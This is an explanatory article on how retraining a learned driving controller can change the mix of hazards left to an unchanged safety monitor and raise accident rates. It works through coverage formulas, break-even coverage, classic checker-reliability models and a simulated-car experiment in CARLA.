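# Rare interaction failures in learned autonomous systems and how safety cases treat them

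## Learned controllers, safety monitors and safety cases

An automated vehicle often relies on two parts to avoid accidents. A controller, trained by machine learning, does the driving. A safety monitor, usually much simpler, detects approaching collisions and brakes when the controller has made a mistake. If a developer retrains the controller so that it gets into fewer dangerous situations, but leaves the monitor unchanged, the car may crash more often than before. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) produced this outcome with an immature simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. In heavy traffic, a later version of the controller would have crashed 26% less often per kilometre than an earlier one without the monitor, but with the monitor active the car crashed 18% more often.

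The controller had improved and the monitor was unchanged, but a larger share of the remaining dangerous situations were ones the monitor handled badly. This is an example of an interaction failure, an accident or loss of safety that comes from how parts, vehicles or people act on one another rather than from one part judged alone. An unwelcome surprise, which Terrosi and colleagues call a "nasty surprise", is an interaction failure in which improving the controller makes the monitor less effective or raises the vehicle's accident rate. It is a practical problem for anyone who has to argue, or judge an argument, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the road.

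### The two parts and how engineers score them

The controller takes in data from cameras and other sensors and puts out steering, throttle and brake commands. It must avoid collisions while also reaching the destination, obeying traffic law and giving a smooth ride. Some developers build it as a chain of modules for tasks such as perception and planning, which lets a monitor check each module's output while the car drives. Others train one neural network to turn sensor data directly into motion, which is known as end-to-end learning. A monitor paired with an end-to-end controller has no intermediate results to check, so it can react only to what the car is about to do.

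Such a network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, over many steps. Nobody writes down the rules it follows. A checkpoint is a saved version of the controller at one stage of training. A later checkpoint has had more training but does not necessarily drive better. For safety purposes, it makes sense to treat two checkpoints as two different drivers, even though they have the same name and hardware.

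Unlike the learned controller, the monitor in the simulated car was a conventional program with no machine learning. It used a lidar, a laser sensor that maps the distance to surrounding objects, while the controller relied on different sensors. The monitor compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on whatever lay ahead, and triggered emergency braking when the gap became too short for the speed. Separate sensors are good practice because a fault in one set, such as a dazzled camera, leaves the other set working. However, the two sets can still share some weaknesses. For example, neither a camera nor a lidar can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

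*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a common approach in complex engineering: limit the parts that need a high degree of trust and put the protection into a simpler system. Engineers can check a short braking program against a specification far more easily than they can check a neural network. The idea is older than self-driving cars and has many names; *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists safety kernels, safety managers, safety bags and emergency layers among them. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car with driver assistance, runs software from the chip company NVIDIA that pairs an end-to-end driving system with what Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, calls a "parallel classical safety stack". That stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and carrying out the plan, so it does more than trigger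 the brakes, but the division of labour is similar.

A hazardous situation is one in which the controller's behaviour would lead to an accident if nothing intervened. Engineers need to identify these situations before they can score a monitor, because its coverage is the fraction of them in which it prevents the accident. If a controller gets into 100 hazardous situations and the monitor prevents 90 of the accidents, the monitor's coverage is 90%. Detecting an obstacle but braking too late lowers coverage as much as missing the obstacle altogether.

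A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the monitor raises an alert when the controller's behaviour would not have led to a crash. False alarms can be dangerous because hard braking can cause the car behind to run into the vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues describe such collisions as frequent in the road testing of some autonomous vehicles. Having the monitor brake at every doubtful moment would therefore increase coverage, but also the risk of these collisions.

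Coverage is an average over different kinds of hazardous situations. A monitor might prevent nearly every collision with a stationary car ahead but very few with a cyclist who cuts in from the side. The hazard mix is the relative frequency of each kind of situation for a given controller. Both the mix and the coverage also depend on where the vehicle drives, so any figure for them is specific to an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, traffic, speeds) in which the system is meant to operate.

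### Other interactions, and the difference between rare and unforeseen

Interaction failures can occur between the controller and the monitor, and also between other components. Retraining can leave the monitor with the hazards it handles worst, or the controller can learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger risky emergency braking. Two features that each work as designed can also issue conflicting commands, as when cruise control accelerates to hold its set speed while a collision-avoidance function brakes.

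Driverless cars that cope well enough alone can obstruct each other and everyone else. On 4 July 2026, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), Waymo robotaxis stopped in the gridlock around San Francisco's fireworks, blocked travel lanes and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people. Failures between vehicles and people arise from how each responds to the other. News Anyway also reports that the US road safety regulator wrote to the major developers on 8 July, documenting driverless vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters.

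Developers tend to call such incidents "edge cases", a term that conflates rare events with unforeseen ones. An unforeseen event is one that nobody on the development team thought of beforehand, however often it happens. A severe earthquake in San Francisco is rare, but everyone can foresee it. Ordinary events can also go unforeseen. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

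Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, prefers to define an edge case as anything the training data under-represents or leaves out, whether or not a human would find it odd. He compares the problem to studying a lottery from a sample of a million tickets, which will almost certainly not include the grand prize, the outcome people care about most. Driving has a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of event types that are each too rare to show up in the data but together carry too much risk to ignore. Some of these events involve only familiar objects. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding up a portable one both involve a person, a pole and a sign, but they call for different driving. The car can go after stopping at the fixed sign, but it must wait for the worker to turn the portable one.

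If a rare hazard has been listed, a developer can stage it in simulation, measure how well the monitor copes and estimate how often it will arise. A developer can do none of this for an unforeseen hazard until it is found, either through some kind of search or through monitoring after the vehicles are on the road. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it, and concludes that field monitoring is necessary. An unwelcome surprise can belong to either class, because engineers now know that this type of hazard exists but may not have listed the particular situations that a retrained controller will leave to the monitor.

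### The safety case and its readers

A developer has to set all this out in a safety case. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular environment. The claim might be that a certain robotaxi, in a certain city and below a certain speed, will have fewer than some number of injury accidents per million hours. The evidence includes test results, simulation runs and design analyses. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, a record of a million kilometres without a crash supports the claim only if the roads driven were similar to those in the claim and the software was the same as the version on sale, and the argument has to establish both.

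A safety case specifies an environment because a system's hazards depend on where it is used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that may be physically the same machine in a retirement home and in a factory, but with quite different hazards in each.

The first reader of a safety case is whoever in the company decides whether to deploy. Regulators increasingly come next. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that permit applicants under California's new rules must submit a "comprehensive description" of their safety case, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles will review, possibly with outside experts. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that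 the rules should take effect in January 2027 and that manufacturers will need evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". The proposal for these rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), asks each manufacturer to document a comprehensive safety case. According to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. With fewer fixed tests, a reviewer who accepts a bad argument is less likely to catch the mistake before the vehicles are in use.

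### The case for measuring the two parts separately

Engineers cannot establish that a vehicle's accident rate lies below some very low bound by inspecting its controller or by driving it and counting accidents. Conventional verification checks a design against its specification, but a neural network has no explicit design that anyone derived from a specification. Nolte and colleagues add that such models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, and that slight changes in the input can change the output considerably. Road testing would take an impractical number of hours because the accident rates in question are so low.

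The attractive way out is to measure two things that are easier to measure. One is the hazard rate, meaning how often the controller, per hour or per kilometre, gets into a hazardous situation. The other is the monitor's coverage. Then

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

where (1 − coverage) is the fraction of hazardous situations in which the monitor fails to prevent the accident. Take some invented round numbers. If the controller gets into one hazardous situation every 10,000 hours, and the monitor's coverage is 99.9%, the vehicle should have one accident every 10 million hours. To observe ten accidents directly, a test fleet would have to drive for about 100 million hours. To observe ten hazardous situations it needs about 100,000 hours, and engineers can find the coverage in simulation, where they can stage hazardous situations by the thousand instead of waiting for them.

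The best-known supporter of this reasoning, the driving-systems maker Mobileye, applies it to a slightly different arrangement. Mobileye builds one sensing channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar, and each produces a full model of the surroundings. Neither channel monitors the other in the sense above, but the chance that both miss an object is still calculated by multiplying the chances that each one does. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together about once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the target rate, and a fleet of 100 vehicles could check one channel in a few months. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that, for a still stricter target, this approach requires roughly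 100,000 examples per system instead of a billion.

These supporters acknowledge that the saving depends on the two channels failing independently, or nearly so, and the 2017 paper formally defines approximate independence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates that testing two subsystems separately cuts the data required from 1.5 trillion frames to 52.2 million in the best case, but warns that the strategy applies only if the subsystems are independent. The approach is still in use. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists it among the ways to reduce a validation burden, but cautions that it may be hard to say how much confidence the separate results provide in the whole system.

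For a controller and a monitor, the corresponding condition is that the coverage figure from the tests is right for the hazardous situations this particular controller creates. A developer might satisfy that for one checkpoint with a great deal of work, but the argument is commercially appealing because it promises that the work won't have to be repeated. Traditional safety practice changes a critical system as little as possible and documents every change, whereas developers of learned controllers routinely collect data from their fleets and retrain. NVIDIA advertises vehicles that are "perpetually improving through data and software". Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that each software update requires hundreds of millions of hours of validation data in the conventional design, where all the sensors feed a single model of the surroundings, compared with tens of thousands of hours for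 a separate channel. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) makes the same point about updates but gives a smaller gap, with tens of thousands of hours instead of millions.

A safety monitor's coverage depends on the mix of hazards it faces, and retraining the controller changes that mix. For this reason, Terrosi and colleagues reject two shortcuts that would reduce the work of updating a safety argument after retraining. The first combines the new controller's measured hazard rate with the old coverage figure for the unchanged monitor. The second assumes, without new measurements, that a controller that produces fewer hazardous situations must make the vehicle safer.

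## Calculating the accident rate of a controller and monitor together

For any given controller and monitor, accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage), by the definition of coverage. Splitting the hazards into classes makes it possible to calculate how far retraining can shift the coverage and when that shift makes the vehicle less safe.

### Splitting hazardous situations into classes

Suppose engineers sort hazardous situations into classes, such as "stopped car ahead" or "pedestrian stepping out", so that each situation belongs to exactly one class. For class i, let λᵢ be the number of such situations that the controller creates per million kilometres. Let cᵢ be the within-class coverage, the fraction of them in which the monitor prevents the accident. The monitor then fails in a fraction 1 − cᵢ of class i, and

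accident rate = Σ λᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all the classes. Write H for the total hazard rate, the sum of all the λᵢ. The hazard mix is the set of fractions λᵢ/H, and the overall coverage is

C = Σ (λᵢ/H) cᵢ

C is the average of the within-class coverages, weighted by the hazard mix. Substituting it into the first equation gives the earlier formula, accident rate = H(1 − C). The cᵢ measure how well the monitor handles each kind of hazard, but the weights depend on the controller. A claim such as "this monitor has 99% coverage" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the controller and the operational design domain.

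The following figures are invented to illustrate the effect. Rates are per million kilometres.

| | Within-class coverage | Old controller: hazards | Old controller: accidents | New controller: hazards | New controller: accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: stopped car ahead | 0.95 | 90 | 4.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Class B: pedestrian stepping out | 0.30 | 10 | 7.0 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 11.5 | 30 | 14.5 |
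| Overall coverage | | 0.885 | | 0.517 | |

Hazardous situations fell by 70% but accidents rose by 26%, even though the monitor was unchanged. The old coverage figure was high because nine tenths of the old controller's mistakes were of a kind the monitor handles well. An engineer who multiplied the new hazard rate by the old miss rate would predict 30 × 0.115, or about 3.5 accidents, roughly a quarter of the actual number.

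Different roads or weather can also change the mix of conditions a vehicle meets, even without retraining. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) calculates a vehicle's accident probability per mile in much the same way, by adding up the accident probability in each operating condition, weighted by how often the vehicle meets that condition. If rare conditions become common, the predicted accident rate can rise even though the fleet has had no accidents.

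### When an update can raise the accident rate

The accident rate is a sum of terms λᵢ(1 − cᵢ), so an update can raise it only by making some class of hazard more frequent (raising λᵢ) or by reducing coverage within a class (lowering cᵢ). In the example, class B hazards became twice as frequent.

Overall coverage can fall without either of these. If the new controller had cut class A to 10 and left class B at 10, overall coverage would have dropped from 0.885 to 0.625, but accidents would have fallen from 11.5 to 7.5. A drop in coverage is a reason to redo the calculation, but it doesn't by itself show that the vehicle is more dangerous.

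*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this milder outcome for a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray. The monitor was a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, and it judged from a camera image whether each attempt had succeeded. The controller learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the monitor's mistakes could not influence the training. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The paper tracks one failure, the "hover", in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor. The monitor wrongly passed 31.1% of hovers from the untrained controller and 50.0% of those that remained during training. But hovers had become so rare that the missed ones fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

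When all hovers are counted as one class of failure, the monitor's coverage fell from about 69% to 50%, but most of that fall disappears when they are split by height. If the bottom of the cube is below the tray's rim, the rim can hide the gap beneath the cube from the low camera. The monitor missed 431 of 499 below-rim hovers from the untrained controller and 82 of 91 during training, compared with 66 of 1,093 and 4 of 84 higher hovers. The miss rate within each height band barely changed, but the share of hovers below the rim rose from 31% to 52%. Hovers became rarer in both bands, so the rule above correctly implies fewer missed failures in total.

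The result comes from one monitor, one task and one camera position. Part of the shift came from the fitting procedure. When Guan and colleagues refitted the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, the share of hovers that the monitor missed still rose to 41.4%.

The same thing can happen inside a class of driving hazards. "Stopped car ahead" includes a slow approach on a straight road and a fast approach round a bend. If a retrained controller drives a little faster, fast approaches will make up more of the class, and coverage for the class will fall even though the monitor responds to each situation as before. In principle, engineers could keep splitting classes until each held one exact situation, which the monitor either handles or does not. The accident rate could then rise only if a situation the monitor cannot handle became more frequent.

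In practice nobody has such a list, which limits what the rule can establish, because it requires the frequency of every class before and after the update. An unlisted class adds λᵢ(1 − cᵢ) to the true accident rate but nothing to the calculated one, so the vehicle can become more dangerous even when every listed class has improved. Guan and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Before training, they tested the same monitor and camera on a prepared set of failures. The monitor wrongly passed none of them, so they recorded it as having no blind spot. All the hovers in that set were above the rim. In later training runs, hovers made up 81% of the failures that the monitor passed.

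Test drivers will also meet some hazardous situations that fit no class. An assessor can put these in a separate class and conservatively assume that the monitor prevents none of the accidents. This does not account for hazards that never came up in testing. Listed classes can also be too rare to measure. If a hazard arises about once per million kilometres, a test of 100,000 kilometres will probably contain no instance of it and cannot show whether the update doubled its frequency. The class-by-class comparison is therefore much better at detecting an increase in hazards than at ruling one out.

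### The break-even coverage

A developer can also compare totals. Let H₀ and C₀ be the hazard rate and coverage before the update, and H₁ and C₁ the same quantities afterwards. The vehicle is no worse than before if H₁(1 − C₁) is at most H₀(1 − C₀), which rearranges to

C₁ ≥ 1 − (H₀/H₁)(1 − C₀)

The right-hand side is the break-even coverage. For the invented example it is 1 − (100/30) × 0.115, or about 0.617, and the new pair reached only 0.517. In the heavy-traffic comparison by Terrosi and colleagues, the break-even coverage is about 0.66, and the measured coverage was 0.60.

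If the controller improves enough, the break-even coverage falls to zero or below, meaning the new controller without a monitor is at least as safe as the old controller with one. In the example, hazards would have to fall from 100 to 11.5, almost a ninefold improvement. The better the old controller's monitor, the larger the required improvement.

When a monitor catches nearly all hazards, a small drop in its coverage can cancel the benefit of a controller that creates fewer of them. If coverage was 99.9% and an update halves the hazard rate, the new coverage must be at least 99.8% to keep the accident rate from rising. In a thousand staged hazards, that is the difference between one expected miss and two, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The developer would need many thousands of staged hazards, mixed in the proportions that the new controller creates them.

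Small errors in such figures can have large effects. Popov modelled motorway driving with almost 200 road hazards an hour, a rate taken from drone recordings of German traffic. To represent an unreliable monitor, he assumed a one-in-a-million chance that a correctly perceived hazard would still end in an accident. The probability of at least one accident then reached about 0.8 after some 9,000 hours. The same arithmetic applies to the controller errors counted here, although they are far rarer than his hazards, which include ordinary events such as other drivers' manoeuvres.

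A vehicle that reaches break-even is no worse than its predecessor, but the safety case must still show that it is safe enough.

### Popov and Strigini on checkers

Software engineers knew that a checker's coverage depends on what it checks well before anyone used a neural network to control a car. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analysed systems in which a "primary" program does the work and a "checker" looks for errors in its output. In a vehicle, the controller is the primary and the safety monitor is the checker.

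In Popov and Strigini's model, a demand x consists of the primary's inputs and stored values at one moment. The primary produces an output y, and the checker receives both x and y and either raises an alarm or does not. Nobody knows exactly which faults the primary contains, so the model treats it as a random draw from all the programs that the development process might have produced. This describes a learned controller rather well, since repeating a training run with different random numbers gives a different network.

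They then define two quantities for each demand. The difficulty of the demand, θ(x), is the probability that a primary drawn in this way fails on it. The checker's coverage on that demand, C(x), is the probability that the checker catches the failure if there is one. It can lie between 0 and 1 because different primaries may produce different wrong outputs on the same demand, and the checker may catch only some of them. Averaging over demands as they occur in use gives

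probability of an undetected failure = E[θ] × (1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C)

where E stands for the average and Cov for the covariance, a measure of how the two quantities vary together. The covariance is negative if the checker does worst on the demands where the primary fails most, and undetected failures are then more common than the simple product suggests.

In another invented example, a car meets half its demands by day and half at night. Its controller fails on 1 in 1,000 demands by day and 9 in 1,000 at night, an average of 5 in 1,000. The monitor catches 90% of the failures by day and 50% at night, an average of 70%. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average share missed gives 5 × 0.3, or 1.5 undetected failures per 1,000 demands. The true figure is the average of 0.1 by day and 4.5 at night, which is 2.3. Most failures happen at night, when the monitor is weak, so it catches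 only 54% of failures overall.

A test team makes this mistake if it measures coverage in each driving condition and weights the results by the time the car spends in each. The correct weights are the shares of the controller's failures that occur in each condition. Popov and Strigini point out that the sign of the covariance is generally unknown, so a figure that leaves it out could be too high or too low. For cars there is some reason to expect a negative sign, because heavy rain and hidden pedestrians are hard for most kinds of sensor to deal with.

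Popov and Strigini's main objection was that checkers received less scrutiny than pairs of programs written separately for the same job. For decades, some critical systems have used such pairs in the hope that the two programs would not fail together. Experiments, the best known by Knight and Leveson, showed that separately written programs do not fail independently, and engineers became wary of multiplying their failure probabilities. They were less wary with checkers, largely because a checker is simpler than the program it checks and does a different job. But the equation for a checker has the same form as the one for a pair of programs, a product corrected by a covariance, so an assessor cannot work out the reliability of either kind of system from separate measurements of its parts.

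Checkers are harder to assess than duplicated programs in one respect. Testers can measure the failure probability of each duplicated program by running it alone, but a checker's coverage is defined only for a specified primary or population of primaries.

The paper also described the unwelcome surprise in general terms, 12 years before Terrosi and colleagues produced an example. While fixing a bug whose effects the checker always caught, a programmer might introduce another whose effects it never catches. The only improvements certain to help are those that correct the primary's behaviour on some demands without breaking it on any others. Retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee this, because the same weights affect its behaviour in many situations.

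Popov and Strigini still accept that a checker may be cheaper than a second program and may catch more failures. They also describe a case in which a coverage figure measured in the laboratory holds in normal use. To test how well a computer tolerates cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to more intense radiation with the same mix of particles. Faults become more frequent, but there is no reason to expect their relative proportions to change. A coverage figure measured by deliberately planting software bugs may not hold, because the planted bugs may have little in common with the real ones. Hazards staged in simulation are similar to planted bugs, unless the simulation runs the actual controller and the controller produces its own errors.

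Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, object that the 2010 model treats every output as either right or wrong. A pedestrian detector may find four people out of five, and missing someone on the pavement is less serious than missing someone in the road. They propose scoring a monitor by its effect on expected future safety and on the completion of the task. The objection matters less here, because this section's calculation counts a situation as hazardous only if a crash would follow. It still applies to severity, since the sum counts a scraped bumper and a death as one accident each. Multiplying each class by a severity weight would correct that. Guerin and colleagues agree with Popov and Strigini on the central point, that their scores are valid only for a specific model in a specific operating domain.

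### Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" monitor

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to avoid the covariance when the monitor is so simple that engineers can plausibly claim it has no design faults.

The idea grew out of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems could shut down the reactor. The main one ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim it was free of faults, so its designers had to show only that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup was hard-wired and far simpler. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system, or channel, "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Assessors might assign a probability to a channel being perfect, though no regulator would accept its perfection as certain.

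Let pA be the probability that the main channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the backup is not perfect. If the backup is perfect, the system cannot fail. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the main channel does. The system then fails only when the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design. Once pA is known, learning that fact tells an assessor nothing about whether the main channel will fail on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and

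probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB

The controller's probability of failure on a demand can be multiplied by the monitor's probability of being imperfect, because imperfection does not vary from demand to demand and so cannot be correlated with how difficult a demand is. The failure probabilities of two ordinary channels cannot be multiplied in this way, because a demand that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other.

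After retraining the controller, the developer would need a new hazard rate but could keep the old pB. A change in the hazard mix would not invalidate the bound, because a perfect monitor has a coverage of 1 in every class of hazard and the bound already assumes that an imperfect one is useless. A pB of 0.001 means that there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor's design is flawed, not that the monitor misses one hazard in 1,000. If the design is flawed, every vehicle in the fleet has the same flaw.

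Assessors do not know pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the main channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the people who built the backup may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this with a probability, C, that a common fault defeats both channels. (C does not stand for coverage here.) The bound becomes approximately C + PA × PB, where the capital letters stand for the assessors' estimates. They suggest that 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for PA and 0.01 for PB are plausible for a well-made system, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00002 per demand. Reducing PA and PB to 0.0001 each would shrink their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001 because of C.

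A car's monitor watches a controller that operates continuously, and for such arrangements they derive a bound on the rate of failures:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + FA × PB₁

Here FA is the failure rate of the main channel, which for a car is the hazard rate, and PB₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures. M₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a common sensor. In the earlier example of one hazardous situation every 10,000 hours, a PB₁ of 0.001 gives one accident in 10 million hours, the same result as 99.9% coverage. But if a shared component causes both parts to fail once in a million hours, the bound becomes 11 times as high, which is a reason to give the monitor its own sensors.

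### False interventions

A monitor can also intervene needlessly, which Littlewood and Rushby call a Type 2 failure to distinguish it from a missed hazard, or Type 1 failure. They bound the rate of Type 2 failures with a similar expression, M₂ + FB₂ × PB₂. Here M₂ again covers shared components, PB₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, and FB₂ is how often it would intervene needlessly if it were. They then multiply the rate of each type of failure by the loss it causes and add the results to get the total risk.

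A missed hazard can do harm only when the controller has made a mistake, which should be rare. A false intervention can happen at any time during normal driving, so the low hazard rate does not make it less frequent. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that, unless false interventions do little harm, the claim of perfection must be much stronger for them, with a PB₂ of perhaps one in a million, whereas one in 1,000 was enough for missed hazards. Extensive testing without a false intervention would lower FB₂ and relax that requirement.

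They illustrate the trade-off with two incidents on Airbus aircraft. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor registered roll rates above 40 degrees per second. The roll rates were real, but the monitor's designers had considered such rates implausible and taken them as a sign of faulty data, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main cockpit displays.

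In February 2005 an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. An independent device checked for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. If so, the attempt to reduce false alarms contributed to the missed warning.

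For a car, the accident rate needs an extra term for the rear-end collisions that needless braking can cause:

accident rate = Σ λᵢ(1 − cᵢ) + f × h

where f is the rate of false interventions and h is the chance that one of them causes a collision. If the monitor in the worked example braked needlessly 100 times per million kilometres, and one time in 50 led to a collision, it would add two accidents to the old total of 11.5. Retraining can change f as well, and the break-even coverage does not take this into account.

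Evidence on how much false alarms matter is mixed. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for learned robot controllers, found that one monitor tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5% had a rate of 26.5% in the evaluation. Another kept its rate to 2.3%, but acting on its alarms still did more harm than good. In Popov's motorway model, false alarms did not visibly worsen safety. But that model had to assume how often a false alarm leads to an accident, because no dataset supplied the figure, so it is weak evidence that braking monitors can raise frequent false alarms without making driving less safe.

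### Whether a monitor that relies on sensors could be perfect

On Flight 903 the monitor did exactly what its specification required. Littlewood and Rushby draw a distinction from this that is very important for cars. Engineers can prove that a program raises an alarm whenever a certain condition holds in its data, and such a program could be perfect. But whether the condition matches the real event depends on the sensors and the situation, so the match varies from one demand to the next and has to be "measured as reliability, not perfection".

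*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) makes the same point formally, using the example of an aircraft landing near ground vehicles. It defines an "ideal monitor" as the best possible one given what the sensors report. Even that monitor can misjudge the risk, because it has only the vehicles' perceived positions, not their true ones.

Engineers might well prove that the short program in the lidar monitor described earlier is correct. But even a correct program would not prevent an accident if a parked van hid the pedestrian from the lidar, or if the pedestrian stepped out five metres ahead of a car that needs fifteen to stop.

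The product bound can still apply to part of the problem. Let R be the rate of hazardous situations within the monitor's reach, where the sensor data are right and there is still room to stop, and let U be the rate of all the others. Then

accident rate ≤ R × pB + U

U depends on the controller, so the result again depends on the hazard mix. Suppose every miss in the worked example came from the limits of sensing and braking, not from faults in the program. U is then 11.5 for the old controller and 14.5 for the new one, and proving the program perfect would not change either accident rate.

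A developer can reduce U by having the monitor act on an earlier sign of danger. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem long before any tank ran dry. Similarly, a car's monitor could brake as soon as the controller follows too closely or drives too fast past parked vans. But it would then intervene more often when no crash was coming, which would raise f.

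## Testing for the failure with a deliberately unsafe simulated car

Popov and Strigini's 2010 analysis implied that improving a program could make its checker less useful. Terrosi and colleagues asked whether this effect can be observed in practice when a neural network learns to drive and, if so, what in the training, the surroundings or the monitor's design contributes to it. They had found no earlier study of how further training affects a monitor. Their experiment gave a much clearer answer to the first question than to the second.

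### Why the car had to drive badly

Coverage is a ratio of two counts, so measuring it takes hundreds of hazardous situations. If a controller good enough to sell created one per million kilometres, collecting 600 would take 600 million kilometres of simulated driving. A controller that crashes every two kilometres creates 600 in 1,200 kilometres.

Terrosi and colleagues therefore stopped the training early, at a stage they call "immature". The first saved version of their controller crashed about once per kilometre when it drove alone. The best version still crashed once every 1.8 to 3.4 kilometres, depending on the traffic. Stopping early also helps because a network improves quickly at first, so a few saved versions from one training run can differ greatly in how well they drive. However, the crash rates don't apply to any real car. Terrosi and colleagues offer them only as an existence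 proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often.

### Building the controller, the monitor and the trips

The experiment ran in CARLA 0.8.4, an open-source city-driving simulator with configurable vehicles, pedestrians, weather and sensors. Terrosi and colleagues trained a single end-to-end network to control the car, using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). DDPG is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. They picked it because it handles continuous commands, such as any steering angle between full left and full right, whereas some other methods can only choose from a short list of fixed actions. The code came from Coach, a reinforcement-learning toolkit from Intel's AI laboratory.

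They saved five checkpoints during training and called the resulting controllers C1 to C5, where a higher number means more training. These labels are unrelated to the symbol C for coverage in the equations above.

All five controllers had the same monitor, the lidar braking program described at the start. Terrosi and colleagues wrote it with the Point Cloud Library, open-source software for processing laser scans, and took part of the design from a public obstacle-detection project. The simulated lidar imitated a real sensor, the Velodyne HDL-64E, with some modifications because a faithful simulation would have taken too much computing power.

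CARLA's city has 150 predefined locations. One trip started at each location and went through a random sequence of 15 others. The experimenters ran every trip at four levels of traffic: the default of 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, twice the pedestrians, twice the vehicles, and twice both. Heavier traffic should make the controller's task harder, though not necessarily the monitor's. The experimenters ran each combination of trip and traffic level with four seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generators.

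This gives 150 × 4 × 4 = 2,400 scenarios, or 600 at each traffic level. All five controllers ran the same 2,400, so none could score better by getting easier trips. The simulator advanced in fixed steps of a tenth of a second, so "two seconds before the crash" meant 20 steps in every run, however busy the computer was.

### Replaying each crash with the monitor switched on

To measure coverage, the experimenter has to know what would have happened without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues found this out by running every scenario twice:

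1. Let the controller drive alone until it crashes or reaches the destination. Record the starting conditions and every command it gives.
2. If the run ended in a crash, mark the moment two seconds before the impact.
3. Replay the run from the same starting conditions with the recorded commands. The monitor is active and the simulator logs its alerts at every step, but an alert cannot yet apply the brakes.
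4. From the two-second mark onwards, let an alert trigger emergency braking. If the car avoids the collision, end the run and count a success. If it still crashes, count a miss.

Coverage is the number of successes divided by the number of crashes in the first set of runs. Any alert before the two-second mark counts as a false alarm.

Holding back the monitor's brakes keeps the two runs the same until the last two seconds. Letting it brake freely throughout the second trip would spoil the comparison. Suppose the controller, driving alone, hits a pedestrian after three kilometres. On the second trip, the monitor brakes needlessly after one kilometre, so the car reaches the crossing a few seconds later, when the pedestrian has gone. The monitor would get credit for preventing an accident it never detected. The delay could just as easily lead to an accident that didn't happen on the first trip.

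Terrosi and colleagues chose a two-second window based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to react and the braking distance. At that speed the car covers about 28 metres in two seconds, roughly twice the distance it needs to brake hard on a dry road. The fixed window slightly inflates the monitor's false-alarm score, because a correct warning 2.5 seconds before a crash counts as false. The monitor is still credited with a success as long as the alert is still on, or comes on again, when the brakes become available.

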